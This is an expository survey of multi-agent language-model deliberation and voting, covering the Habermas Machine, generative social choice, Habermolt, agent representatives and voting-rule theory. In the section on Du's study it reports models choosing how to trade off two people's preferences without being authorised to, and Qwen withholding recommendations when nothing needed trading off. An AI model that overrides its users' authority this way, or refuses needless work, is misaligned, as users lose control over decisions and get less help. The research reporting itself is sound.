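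Sela measures how far the leading option's first-choice votes exceed an even split, as a share of the largest possible excess. A 3–2–2 split scores 14%, a 5–1–1 split 57%, and a unanimous vote 100%.

| Topic | One model | Different models | Different models with a coherence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% | 46.1% | 40.8% |
| Housing | 46.0% | 22.9% | 26.6% |

Using different models reduced concentration by more than 20 percentage points on both topics. On housing, public housing won 23 of the 25 baseline runs, but in the mixed runs rent control won 15, public housing 12 and deregulation 3, with 5 ties. On child welfare, one option won almost every run in both versions, but that agreement may have been reasonable because the option offered families far more support than the others.

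The last column shows the results with an added check on whether the evaluators reasoned from their assigned values. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, read each evaluator's reasoning and a definition of its value, but not its vote, and gave a coherence score from 0 to 1. The system multiplied the evaluator's Borda points by this score. For child welfare, the check mostly reduced the influence of evaluators who agreed with the majority, so concentration fell. For housing, the evaluators for the two highest-scoring values, performance and risk tolerance, both usually favoured deregulation. Concentration rose slightly, though not significantly, and the Borda winner changed in 19 of the 35 runs.

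Such a check can put a group at a disadvantage for having a poor spokesperson. In the hospital example, B has 11 Borda points and A has 10. If a judge gives the patient advocate's reasoning a coherence score of 0.6 and the other roles a 1, B drops to 9.8 points and A wins. The patients' interests haven't changed, but they now count for less because a weaker model argued for them. This is another form of the objection from eloquence. Sela recommends reporting the results with and without the weighting, so readers can see when it changes the outcome.

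The study's baseline used only one model, so its high concentration may be partly specific to Mistral-7B. The mixed version changed both the debaters and the evaluators, so either change could explain the difference. The study also had no version without a debate, so it can't show that debate caused the agreement.

### Can one model hold several perspectives?

Instructions have some effect on copies of the same model. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues), agents debated 131 relationship dilemmas, and giving them personas that varied in age, ideology and other traits changed both their initial positions and the outcomes. Keeping the perspectives distinct during a long conversation seems harder. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* studied debates between seven models on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation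 moved towards a way of talking typical of that model, whatever the topic.

Using different models produces more variety, but the variety may not reflect the assigned values. Three of Sela's seven evaluators had the same value, security, yet two of them disagreed because they ran on different models. One, running on Gemma 2, consistently favoured established methods and had an average coherence score of about 0.97 on child welfare. The other, running on a version of Qwen for programmers, scored about 0.59 and often drifted into arguments about performance.

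A designer could test for this by rotating the models through the roles to see whether the patient advocate's ranking depends on the role or on the model playing it. If it depends on the model, the panel shows how the models differ and reveals little about the conflict between patients and doctors. Sela's experiment kept each model in one role and used models with at most about 12 billion parameters. Larger models may follow their roles more faithfully, but that would need to be tested separately.

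### Changing the winner in a tutoring system

The agents in these experiments argue about fixed options, but in practice agents can also improve their proposals. *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) studies a tutor made up of four agents. One breaks the task into steps, one corrects misconceptions, one keeps the student motivated, and one asks the student to reflect on their own thinking (metacognition). All four are meant to help the student learn, but the student can receive only one reply at a time.

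Each agent proposes a reply, then names a strength and a weakness of every proposal without knowing which agent wrote it. The agents vote on the original proposals, revise them, and vote again. Only the second vote counts. The experiment compared four voting rules with a single tutor in 1,200 interactions, using 40 science and programming tasks and six types of simulated student.

| Voting rule | Leader changed between votes | Share of support that moved | Needed a fixed tie-break | Most frequent winner |
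|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 70% | 41% | 10% | Metacognition, 89 of 222 |
| Ranking with Borda points | 59% | 20% | 5% | Steps, 77 of 223 |
| Dividing 25 points | 56% | 8% | 3% | Metacognition, 113 of 236 |
| Approval | 64% | 36% | 14% | Metacognition, 70 of 234 |

In one example, a simulated student couldn't decide whether "altitude" or "elevation" is the word for height above sea level. The agent that corrects misconceptions gave a direct answer and led the first vote 34 points to 31. The metacognition agent then revised its question to ask which word fits better when the student imagines measuring from sea level, and won 35 to 25.

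Qiu and Gill conclude that critique and revision meaningfully change which reply wins. The example supports this, but the percentages are weaker evidence than they look. If the two votes were unrelated and all four proposals were equally likely to win, the leader would change 75% of the time. When agents divided 25 points, only 8% of the support moved, yet the leader changed in 56% of cases, so many of the first leads must have been tiny. The experiment did not include a second vote on unrevised proposals, which would have shown how often the leader changes by chance. The first vote also came after the agents had reviewed the proposals, so the comparison misses any effect of the reviews on that vote.

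The voting rule clearly affected which agent won. The metacognition agent won 48% of the time when agents divided points among the proposals and 19% of the time when they ranked them. The rule's effect on learning was less clear. On the science questions, all four voting systems improved the simulated students' scores slightly, by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the single tutor's students got slightly worse. On programming, the single tutor did about as well as the best voting system in getting students to write working code.

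### Telling reasons from conformity

Persuasion and conformity both end in agreement, so a designer has to look at how the agents reached it. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* proposes measuring, among other things, whether agents respond to one another's points and whether influence runs mostly in one direction. These measures matched human judgments of debates more closely than outcome measures such as consensus did. By this standard, the debates between GPT and Gemini would look suspicious, because nearly all the influence ran one way.

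Another approach is to look at the reasons an agent gives after changing its position. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had a separate model list up to five values in each explanation, then measured how much the two debaters' lists overlapped. In debates that began with disagreement, the overlap grew by 30% to 60% when the models reached consensus and by only 6% to 17% when they did not. However, a model that gives in can also copy its partner's vocabulary, so the overlap can't prove that the reasons caused the change.

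Experiments that vary the reasons give stronger evidence. A designer could show an agent only its partner's verdict, the verdict with a good argument, or the verdict with an irrelevant argument. An agent that responds to reasons should change its position mainly when it sees the good argument, and speaking order should make little difference. Asking for a private verdict after the discussion is less informative than it would be with people, because the agent's prompt usually still contains everything the others wrote.

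Small models may fail such tests. When Sela showed evaluators criticism from an opposing perspective, even one relevant counterargument often made them abandon their position. When Sela instead asked them to check their own reasoning against their assigned value, no vote changed in ten runs. The evaluators either held or abandoned their positions completely, and never seemed to consider an objection and reject it.

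Even an agent that responds only to good reasons may concede too much. A patient is entitled to decide, after hearing the doctors' arguments, that her pain should count for less than she thought, but an agent that speaks for patients can't make that decision for them. The agent can reasonably raise its score for policy A once the hospital offers evening appointments, because that changes how A would affect the patients. If the agent raises the score because the clinical role has convinced it that pain matters less, the hospital should ask the patients before counting the new score.

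## AI mediators and representatives for groups of people

Consulting the people affected by a decision takes time. In the early 2000s, people in the United States questioned whether the rules for allocating donated kidneys were fair, for instance to older patients. After a 20-year process with many rounds of public comment, a new algorithm that weighs ten factors won wide praise from doctors and patient groups. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to explain why language models might help large groups deliberate. A model can act as a mediator, drafting a common position from what people write, or as a representative, speaking for a person who is absent.

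### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas. It consists of two language models. Groups of up to five people consider a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without ever talking to one another directly.

1. Each person writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
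2. The first model writes many candidate statements, for example 32, that try to express what the group has in common.
3. The second model, a personalised reward model, reads one person's opinion and predicts how much that person would agree with each candidate. The system repeats this for everyone and turns the predictions into one ranking per person.
4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the top statements.
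5. The participants rank these statements themselves, which decides the winner.
6. Each person writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to write and select revised statements, and the group ranks those too.
7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question. Steps 3 and 4 amount to a simulated election in which the second model fills in everyone's ballot. When the researchers tested the procedure with parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. The second model was small and already dated, but it predicted participants' rankings better than a large general-purpose model did because it had been trained on their real rankings.

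An earlier version of the system combined predicted scores instead of rankings, using rules that ranged from a plain sum to maximin. Tessler and colleagues note the usual problem that scores are hard to compare between people, and add that participants may gain by exaggerating.

### The Schulze method

The Schulze method chooses a winner from rankings even when the majorities form a cycle. It compares two options, X and Y, using paths. A path from X to Y is a chain of options in which each beats the next in a pairwise vote. Its strength is the size of the smallest majority along it. X finishes above Y if the strongest path from X to Y is stronger than the strongest path from Y to X, and the winner is the option that no other finishes above.

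A Condorcet winner always wins under this method, because no option beats it and so no path leads to it. In the hospital example, policy B is the Condorcet winner. The method matters more if the clinical role falsely claims to rank B last, because the majorities then form a cycle: A beats C by 6 to 3, C beats B by 7 to 2, and B beats A by 5 to 4.

| Pair | Strongest path one way | Strongest path back | Finishes higher |
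|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, C, B: strength 6 | B, A: strength 5 | A |
| A and C | A, C: strength 6 | C, B, A: strength 5 | A |
| C and B | C, B: strength 7 | B, A, C: strength 5 | C |

A wins, so the lie succeeds. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, some lie must succeed under any such rule. The method does have an advantage when a language model writes the candidates, because adding near-copies of a statement can't change whether any other statement wins, as long as everyone ranks the copies next to one another.

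### Agreement, speed and minority views

According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of people who played the role of mediator. That is a modest advantage over an even split. The AI's advantage in speed was much larger, since it needed seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes. Tessler and colleagues see the main opportunity in quick, fair and scalable deliberation, not in superhuman mediation.

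The groups were less divided after the procedure than before it. Statements revised after the critiques also won more approval than the first ones, even after the researchers accounted for participants' extra effort. A demographically representative British sample gave similar results, and on certain topics, different groups moved in the same direction. In surveys, participants said they usually felt able to affect the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

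The researchers compared numerical representations of the texts to find out whose opinions the statements reflected. Statements based only on the opinions weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, so in a group split four to one, the dissenter would have about a fifth of the influence. Statements revised after the critiques gave minority views more than their proportional weight, probably because people who disagree with a draft have more to criticise. This protects dissenters, but participants who notice it have a reason to exaggerate their objections.

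Giving people equal weight in the simulated election also depends on predicting their preferences equally accurately. Suppose three patients in a group of five would prefer statement S and two would prefer T, but one of the three writes in a second language, so the model misinterprets her and predicts that she would prefer T. T then wins 3 to 2, even though the predicted votes are counted correctly. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings so they can correct any errors.

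### Criticisms of automated mediation

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises three critiques of the Habermas Machine. Volpe argues that the system conflicts with Habermas's own theory, which treats consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion rather than the goal around which to organise it. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, target and voting rule already contains a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández warn that such technical solutions can take the politics out of public questions and weaken the organisations that connect citizens with government.

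Other objections concern what the procedure leaves out. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system does not inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. A group that shares a factual mistake could therefore agree on a statement that repeats it. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. In the Habermas Machine, participants read only the group statement, so they have little chance to build trust or learn to see a problem as others do. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but add that people may be more honest when they don't have to face the others.

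A statement that a model writes to win the approval of 1,000 people may be bland, and people could not easily check whether it is based on opinions that nobody expressed. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing the 1,000 into 100 tables of ten, combining the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then combining the ten resulting statements, so that people can inspect the statements at each level.

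But several layers can also magnify a minority's power. In the worst case, if a simple majority controlled every step, 216 people out of 1,000 could determine the result, with six at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Assigning people to tables at random, rather than letting them sit with like-minded neighbours, would make this very unlikely.

### A proportional set of statements

A single statement has to satisfy everyone, which is difficult when people hold opposite views. *Generative social choice* instead produces a *slate*, a short list of statements that may contradict one another, so that every sizeable group finds its view represented. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to predict how well any statement would represent a given person, and to write the statement that best represents a chosen number of people within a group.

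Suppose a hospital wants five statements that represent 100 patients, so each statement should stand for 20 people. The procedure is:

1. Ask the model for a statement that at least 20 people would rate as highly as possible. More exactly, it should maximise the 20th-highest rating.
2. Assign the statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, and set them aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining patients until there are five statements.

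If the model performs both tasks perfectly, the slate satisfies *balanced justified representation*. With n people and k statements, this means that each statement can be assigned to n/k people (rounded up or down) so that no group has a valid complaint. A group of at least n/k people has a valid complaint if, for some rating θ, all of them would rate the same possible statement at least θ, but each rates their assigned statement below θ.

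The proof is by contradiction. Suppose 20 patients had such a complaint, and consider the first of them whom the procedure set aside. All 20 were still available at that point, so the model could have written the statement they wanted, whose 20th-highest rating was at least θ. The statement it did write must have had a 20th-highest rating at least as high, so everyone assigned to it, including that first patient, rated it at θ or more. This contradicts the patient's complaint.

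The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, not only those on a fixed list. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes generative social choice as the only method so far with provable guarantees of representation. The guarantee is fairly weak, though, because only one of the 20 patients needs to receive a statement that she rates at θ or more, and even she may prefer the alternative. Fish and colleagues show that a stricter version, under which 20 patients could never all prefer another statement to the ones assigned to them, can be impossible to satisfy.

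Fish and colleagues tested the method on abortion policy. They collected free-text opinions from 100 people in the United States, produced five statements, and asked 100 different people to judge them. The researchers then assigned the statements to equal-sized groups. In the end, 84 people said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. Five positions on a familiar topic might satisfy many people however they were produced, so it is important to compare the method with simpler ones.

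Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) provide such a comparison in a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*. Their system, PROSE, needs only people's texts and a word limit. It represented people better and more proportionally than four simpler methods on four datasets of drug reviews and online discussions about city improvements. They also proved a version of the guarantee for a model that makes mistakes. As the model's errors grow, a neglected group has to be larger, or its preferred statement a bigger improvement, before the guarantee covers it.

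The follow-up also applies proportional representation to the length of a slate. If nine people hold an opinion and one holds the opposite, the nine get nine tenths of the space. Giving each opinion one equally long statement would suggest an even split.

A hospital can use a slate to learn what its patients want and roughly how many want it. But like other forms of output diversification, a slate doesn't determine whether the hospital should choose policy A, B or C.

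### Habermolt: agents that deliberate while their users are away

Mediators still need people to write, read and return for the next round. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents do this for their users. An agent first interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. At intervals that the user sets, it looks for open discussions, joins those where it judges its notes sufficient, and writes an opinion in the user's name. It can also propose a consensus statement. It then ranks all the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner.

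Discussions are not divided into rounds. When someone proposes a new statement, the system places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents rank it themselves. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the contribution that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. At the time of the study, the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions.

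Low and colleagues tested whether agents that work only from their notes lose what is distinctive about their users. They measured the cosine similarity between opinions in the same discussion, which is close to 1 when texts have the same content and wording.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From its notes | 0.745 | 766 |
| From its notes, with an agent that runs outside the site | 0.747 | 107 |
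| After interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote from their notes began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". The agents from outside the site presumably ran on a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as similar. Longer notes did not make the opinions more varied. Most likely, a model defaults to its own standard view of a topic when it has too little information about the user's view. However, the interviews produced only 33 opinions, and people who take the time for an interview may already hold more distinctive views.

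Users rarely corrected their agents. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only eight ever revised one. Their revisions often softened a claim, for instance by changing the description of AI from "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". A correction updates the agent's notes but not similar opinions the agent has already submitted elsewhere, so the more opinions an agent submits, the more its user may have to find and fix.

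### Ten ways to write one statement

Low and colleagues also used ten of Habermolt's discussions to compare its procedure with nine other ways of producing a statement. In some, one model read all the opinions and wrote a statement. In others, agents ranked candidate statements written by the system. A third group started from candidates that each agent had based on its own user's opinion.

Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the statements. For *representativeness*, each model read an agent's notes and opinion and judged whether the agent would prefer the method's statement or the one from a basic single-model prompt. The score is the share of comparisons the method won, excluding those where the verdict depended on the order of the two statements. *Actionability* runs from 1, a pure principle, to 5, which reads like finished legislation. Each cell gives GPT's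 score first and Claude's second.

| Method | Representativeness | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt with the Schulze method | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| The same rankings with a Bradley–Terry model | 0.57 / 0.88 | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| One model, basic prompt | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model, told to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Agents rank statements written by the system | 0.24 / 0.36 | 2.3 / 1.8 |

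None of the other five methods beat Habermolt on representativeness or the specific prompt on actionability. Low and colleagues conclude that the two goals conflict, because a statement that names an actor and a deadline will lose some supporters. They suggest choosing a balance between them, or asking a model to make Habermolt's winning statement more specific.

This conflict looks much stronger with GPT as the judge than with Claude. In GPT's judgments, agents usually preferred the basic statement to the specific one. In Claude's, they preferred the specific statement 87% of the time, almost as often as they preferred Habermolt's, and it was much more actionable. If Claude is right, a single model with a good prompt can write an actionable statement with very little loss of support. Only the users could settle which judge is right, and nobody asked them. The averages also cover only ten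 discussions, so a few unusual topics could change them.

The voting rule seems to have mattered less than where the statements came from, since replacing the Schulze method with a Bradley–Terry model changed the results only slightly. Habermolt's agents had also written and ranked their statements over weeks, while the other candidate statements came from a single session.

### Speaking for oneself or sending an agent

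In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked how people feel about being represented. They first had agents representing simulated people write rules for groups of AI agents. In all 1,000 discussions, these representatives agreed as early as the procedure allowed, and the simulated people were easily satisfied. General rules can please people who would disagree about priorities, so the researchers switched to a harder task in which each group had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, these included limits on government surveillance and payment for personal data.

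In a preregistered study, 746 people in the United States each tried three ways of setting such a budget, in random order and on randomly chosen topics:

- In direct discussion, the participant talked with four AI agents that played other people.
- With pluralistic agents, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then took part in the discussion for them.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the participant, read four simulated interviews and decided the budget alone.

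Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for agents and 6.1 for the single AI. Most preferred to take part themselves. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The remaining difference in fairness between agents and direct discussion was not statistically significant.

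The 68% matches the results of a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. Agents closed less of the gap on the other two measures of satisfaction, about 58% when participants compared all three processes directly and 40% in the ratings they gave along the way. Agents did better than a single AI on every measure, but how close they came to direct participation depends on how satisfaction was measured.

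In the direct discussion, participants also talked with AI agents rather than other people. When asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, which they had not tried in the study, participants split evenly. In comments explaining the reservations, one person felt "steamrolled" because the agent was too agreeable, and another had found it hard to keep up with the agents in the direct discussion.

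People's views also changed slightly more when they took part themselves. Their preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after sending an agent, though some movement would probably occur if people answered the same question twice. Still, a person who sends an agent to many discussions and reads none of them will have little chance to learn from the other participants.

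### Influence through instructions

Anthis and colleagues also tested what makes an agent influential, in almost 6,000 discussions between agents that represented simulated people. They measured how similar the group's final budget was to the budget each simulated person wanted. If someone wanted to divide the money 40–30–20–10 and the group chose 25–25–25–25, 20% of the money went to different priorities than that person wanted, so the similarity is 80.

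Agents had more influence if they spoke later in each round, or if their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state preferences as numbers. An instruction to argue more analytically made no difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on the other four models, and agents running on Mistral Large had less.

A second experiment of the same size used only Gemini models and found the same pattern. The first two figures here are the average effect of a small change multiplied by the full range the experiment covered.

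| Change | Approximate gain in similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
| Preferences stated as numbers | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | 1.3 |

These effects are substantial compared with the benefit of having an agent at all. On average, a group's budget scored 75.0 points for similarity to what a person wanted when that person had an agent in the group and 68.8 when they did not, so representation added about 6.2 points. If the effects of the three instructions add up, the most and least effective combinations differ by about 9 points, so a person with a badly instructed agent could lose most of the benefit of being represented.

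In the hospital example, suppose a retired lawyer tells his agent to demand that 40% of appointments go to routine check-ups, to explain the demand at length and to concede nothing. A cleaner who answers the interview on her phone between shifts says only that mornings are difficult. Each has one agent, but the lawyer is likely to get more of what he wants, even if her need is greater. Written discussion under aliases hides accent and social status, but it doesn't remove the advantage of knowing how to instruct an agent or being able to pay for a better model.

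If everyone learned to give the same instructions, much of the advantage would probably disappear, and the discussions would be longer and less cooperative. About 80% of participants said they were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Exaggerating preferences worked less well than stating them accurately in the first experiment, and there was no significant difference in the second.

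Some of these inequalities are easy to reduce. The organiser can give every agent the same model and word limit and change the speaking order between rounds. Anthis and colleagues suggest a speaking budget, such as ten contributions that each agent may use at any time. Cooperativeness is harder to standardise, because a person with strong reasons may rightly want an agent that refuses to give way.

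In the final step of these experiments, a separate model read the messages and wrote the budget, so an agent that wrote more could affect the result directly. In the Habermas Machine and Habermolt, each person has one ranking in the final count, however long their opinion is. A vote on several draft budgets would provide the same protection. Longer messages could still influence the drafts, and an agent might rank the drafts differently than its user would, so users should be able to see and correct the rankings before the count.

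## Who chooses the rule, and what happens without agreement

Somebody first has to decide whose rankings the system counts, how much weight each one gets and which rule combines them. In the hospital, policy B wins a pairwise majority vote among the three roles. A would win if the hospital left out either the institution or the patient advocate, and C would win if it left out the clinical role. The result also depends on the rule, since plurality and the weighted sum select A, while Borda, pairwise majority and maximin select B.

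McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on value alignment in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*. They observe that picking an ethical theory for a system is itself a value-laden decision, even if the designers make it without noticing. They recommend that designers document and justify the choice.

### Language models that choose a rule for two people

A language model faces the same choice when two people with different tastes ask it for one recommendation. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) tested this with two established rules. Additive utilitarian aggregation (ADD) adds the two people's ratings and picks the option with the highest total. Least misery (LMS) picks the option whose lower rating is highest, as maximin does. In one test case, the two people rate one option at 1 and 9 and another at 4 and 4. ADD picks the first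 because its total is higher, and LMS picks the second because its lower rating is higher.

Du distinguishes between applying a given rule, choosing a rule when nobody has specified one, and having the authority to make that choice. When given the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus made no mistakes in a total of 1,500 trials, in which each model applied both rules to 250 cases.

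The main experiment used 1,200 cases in which ADD and LMS pick different options out of five. Half had randomly generated ratings, and half had real film ratings from pairs of users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Each model received every case with three prompts. One asked only for a joint recommendation. Another told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult the user first if reasonable approaches would lead to different choices. The third authorised the model to choose a reasonable approach and asked it to explain it briefly.

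| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended one option when the prompt did not say who chooses the rule | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Recommended one option when the user kept the choice | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Recommended one option when the user delegated the choice | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Picked ADD's option after delegation, random ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
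| Picked ADD's option after delegation, film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

The second row mostly shows that the models follow a clear instruction. When they didn't decide, they almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose. The first row matters more for everyday use, because few people think to mention aggregation rules. Without such an instruction, the models nearly always made the decision themselves.

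If people delegate the choice to a model, the result can depend on which model they use and how many times they ask. With their ratings unchanged, two people could get one restaurant from Claude and another from Qwen. Repeating an identical prompt also changed the choice in 20.4% of cases for Claude, 10.0% for Qwen and 8.0% for GPT, so someone who disliked the first answer could rerun the prompt until they got one they preferred.

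Asking the user has drawbacks too. In some of Du's cases, both people had the same favourite, so there was nothing to trade off, but Qwen still withheld a recommendation in 17.2% of these when told to leave trade-offs to the user. The example case also labels the two people "You" and "Other", which suggests that the model consults one of the parties. That person rates ADD's option at 1 and LMS's at 4, so she has an obvious reason to choose LMS. A fair system would have to ask both people, and they might disagree about the rule as well.

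The experiment covered only single exchanges with two people and numerical ratings. People in longer conversations may reveal more about how they want to settle their differences.

### Four ways to end a deliberation

When several agents deliberate, the closure rule determines who has the last word.

| Closure rule | In the hospital | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | B beats A by 5 to 4 | The losing side's reasons no longer count, and agents can vote tactically |
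| Synthesis | One agent writes a policy that is meant to combine the three positions | The text omits a minority's concern or covers up the conflict with vague wording |
| Arbiter | One agent hears the arguments and picks a policy | The arbiter's own preferences decide |
| Referral to a human | A manager receives the options and arguments | Delays, too many cases, or a manager who approves whatever the system lists first |

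A synthesis can look like an agreement when there isn't one. All three roles might accept the sentence "patients with urgent needs come first", but the clinical role would take "urgent" to mean medical risk, while the patient advocate would include someone about to lose her job. The scheduling software still needs a precise rule, so a programmer may end up deciding what "urgent" means.

Pesare, Hose and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems*, warn that a central agent can filter out minority views, whether it acts as an arbiter or writes a summary. If an agent summarises the news, for example, the majority's view may dominate because more articles express it or because the model is biased towards it.

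Referral to a human avoids this only if the system refers the right cases. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) describes a content moderation system that uses disagreement between five copies of one model to decide which posts to refer. The copies judge each post with different priorities: preventing harm, understanding context, applying the community's norms, protecting free expression and following the law. The researchers treat disagreement as a sign that the decision depends on the perspective, not as evidence of the range of human values. They acknowledge that the copies may share blind spots, so a post that all five misjudge may never reach a human moderator.

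A designer can combine closure rules, for instance by accepting a vote's result when the margin is large and referring closer votes to someone else. In the hospital example, the vote is 5 to 4, so a manager would decide between A and B. Somebody has to set the required margin, and a higher margin means the manager decides more cases.

### Designs that report disagreement

Pesare and colleagues propose a *peer-to-peer deliberation pattern* with no central agent. It is meant to ensure that no agent can determine the outcome alone, that the system represents different positions, and that the discussion ends. It works as follows:

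1. Each agent receives a distinct position and can communicate directly with every other agent.
2. The agents exchange arguments while a consensus metric tracks how far they are from a shared position.
3. If the metric shows that the discussion has stalled or become polarised, the system nudges the agents towards a compromise.
4. The discussion stops when the agents agree or when no well-founded compromise emerges. In the latter case, the system shows the user each agent's position and the remaining disagreement, and the user decides.

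In the example of a climate summit summary, one agent emphasises energy independence, another climate action, and a third the concerns of developing countries. The example is hypothetical, so it provides no results on whether the pattern protects minority views better than a central agent does.

The choice of metric could bring back some of the central control that the pattern is meant to remove. Suppose the hospital measures consensus by the share of weight behind the leading policy. At a threshold of five ninths, any two roles can end the discussion without the third. At seven ninths, the clinical role and the patient advocate can end it together, but neither can end it with only the institution. At eight ninths, all three must agree. Nudging agents towards compromise also makes them more likely to merely give in.

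Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, go further and treat a failure to agree as a result worth reporting. Their system supports policymakers and has three main modules:

- The *agent builder* creates agents that represent affected groups, each with demographic characteristics and a value system. The language model proposes these, or the user specifies them.
- The *debate engine* has the agents make proposals and object to one another's arguments. Each objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an agent concedes any objection it leaves unanswered. The system then works out from the network of arguments which proposals survive.
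- The *report engine* evaluates the proposals by several value systems or indicators, such as the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, and the user chooses which ones to apply.

The rule about unanswered objections makes disagreements explicit, but it could reward an agent for raising more objections than the others can answer. The agent builder may matter even more because, as Mayoral-Macau and colleagues point out, later modules can't recover a perspective that it left out.

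KITA AI is a working system that its developers have run in three modes. The first analyses a new policy question. The second tries to reproduce the outcome of a past debate using only web pages from before that debate ended. Because the underlying model may remember the outcome from its training, the third changes the original question and checks whether the proposals change accordingly. The paper gives no measured results for any of these modes, so it doesn't show how accurate the reports are or whether they help policymakers. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues call KITA AI a support tool, "not a decision procedure", and warn against treating its output as a public consultation.

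A related system for disputes over data centres, *EJAI* (2026), gives two personas the same evidence, lets the second respond to the first and summarises the exchange in a table. It, too, leaves the judgment to the public.

These designs suit decisions that can wait. In the hospital, appointments keep coming free while a manager reads the report. A system that can report disagreement therefore also needs a default until someone resolves it, and choosing that default raises the same problem as choosing a disagreement point for bargaining. If a doctor goes on filling the appointments by hand, as in the bargaining example, a long disagreement disadvantages the patient advocate most, and the clinical role has little reason to hurry.

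### Voting on the voting rule

If the roles can't agree on a rule, they could vote on one, but they would need a rule for that vote, and so on. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described this infinite regress in 1962. They turned to unanimity, which lets anyone who prefers the current arrangement block a change.

Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, instead look for voting rules that a group using them would not vote to replace. In their model, a group votes on proposals to change the status quo, and the rule sets how many votes a change needs. Each member has a certain probability of supporting a proposal and wants to be on the winning side as often as possible. A rule is *self-stable* if no other rule could get enough votes to replace it when the vote is held under the current rule.

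Some groups have no self-stable rule. Take five members who independently support a proposal with probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5. A two-vote rule and a three-vote rule give different results only when exactly two members support a proposal. In those cases, each of the three keenest members has a 51% chance of being one of the two supporters, so all three slightly prefer the two-vote rule. That is enough to overturn majority rule. The same calculation for the other rules gives this table:

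| Votes a change needs | Members who prefer the replacement to the current rule | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 votes |
| 2 | 2 | 3 votes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 votes |
| 4 | 4 | 3 votes |
| 5 | 5 | 4 votes |

In every row, enough members prefer the replacement to adopt it, so the group could keep changing its rule forever. Barbera and Jackson find that this happens in fewer than half of all possible groups. A two-tier constitution solves the problem by using one rule for ordinary decisions and a stricter one for changing that rule. If the five members use majority rule but need four votes to change it, the three members keenest on change can no longer replace it by themselves. Barbera and Jackson prove that every group has at least one stable constitution of this kind, and that majority rule is always stable if changing it requires unanimity.

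However, a stable rule isn't necessarily fair, and someone must first adopt the constitution. The result also covers only votes between the status quo and one alternative. For three or more options, an earlier theorem by Semih Koray shows that only a dictatorship always selects itself if preferences can vary widely enough.

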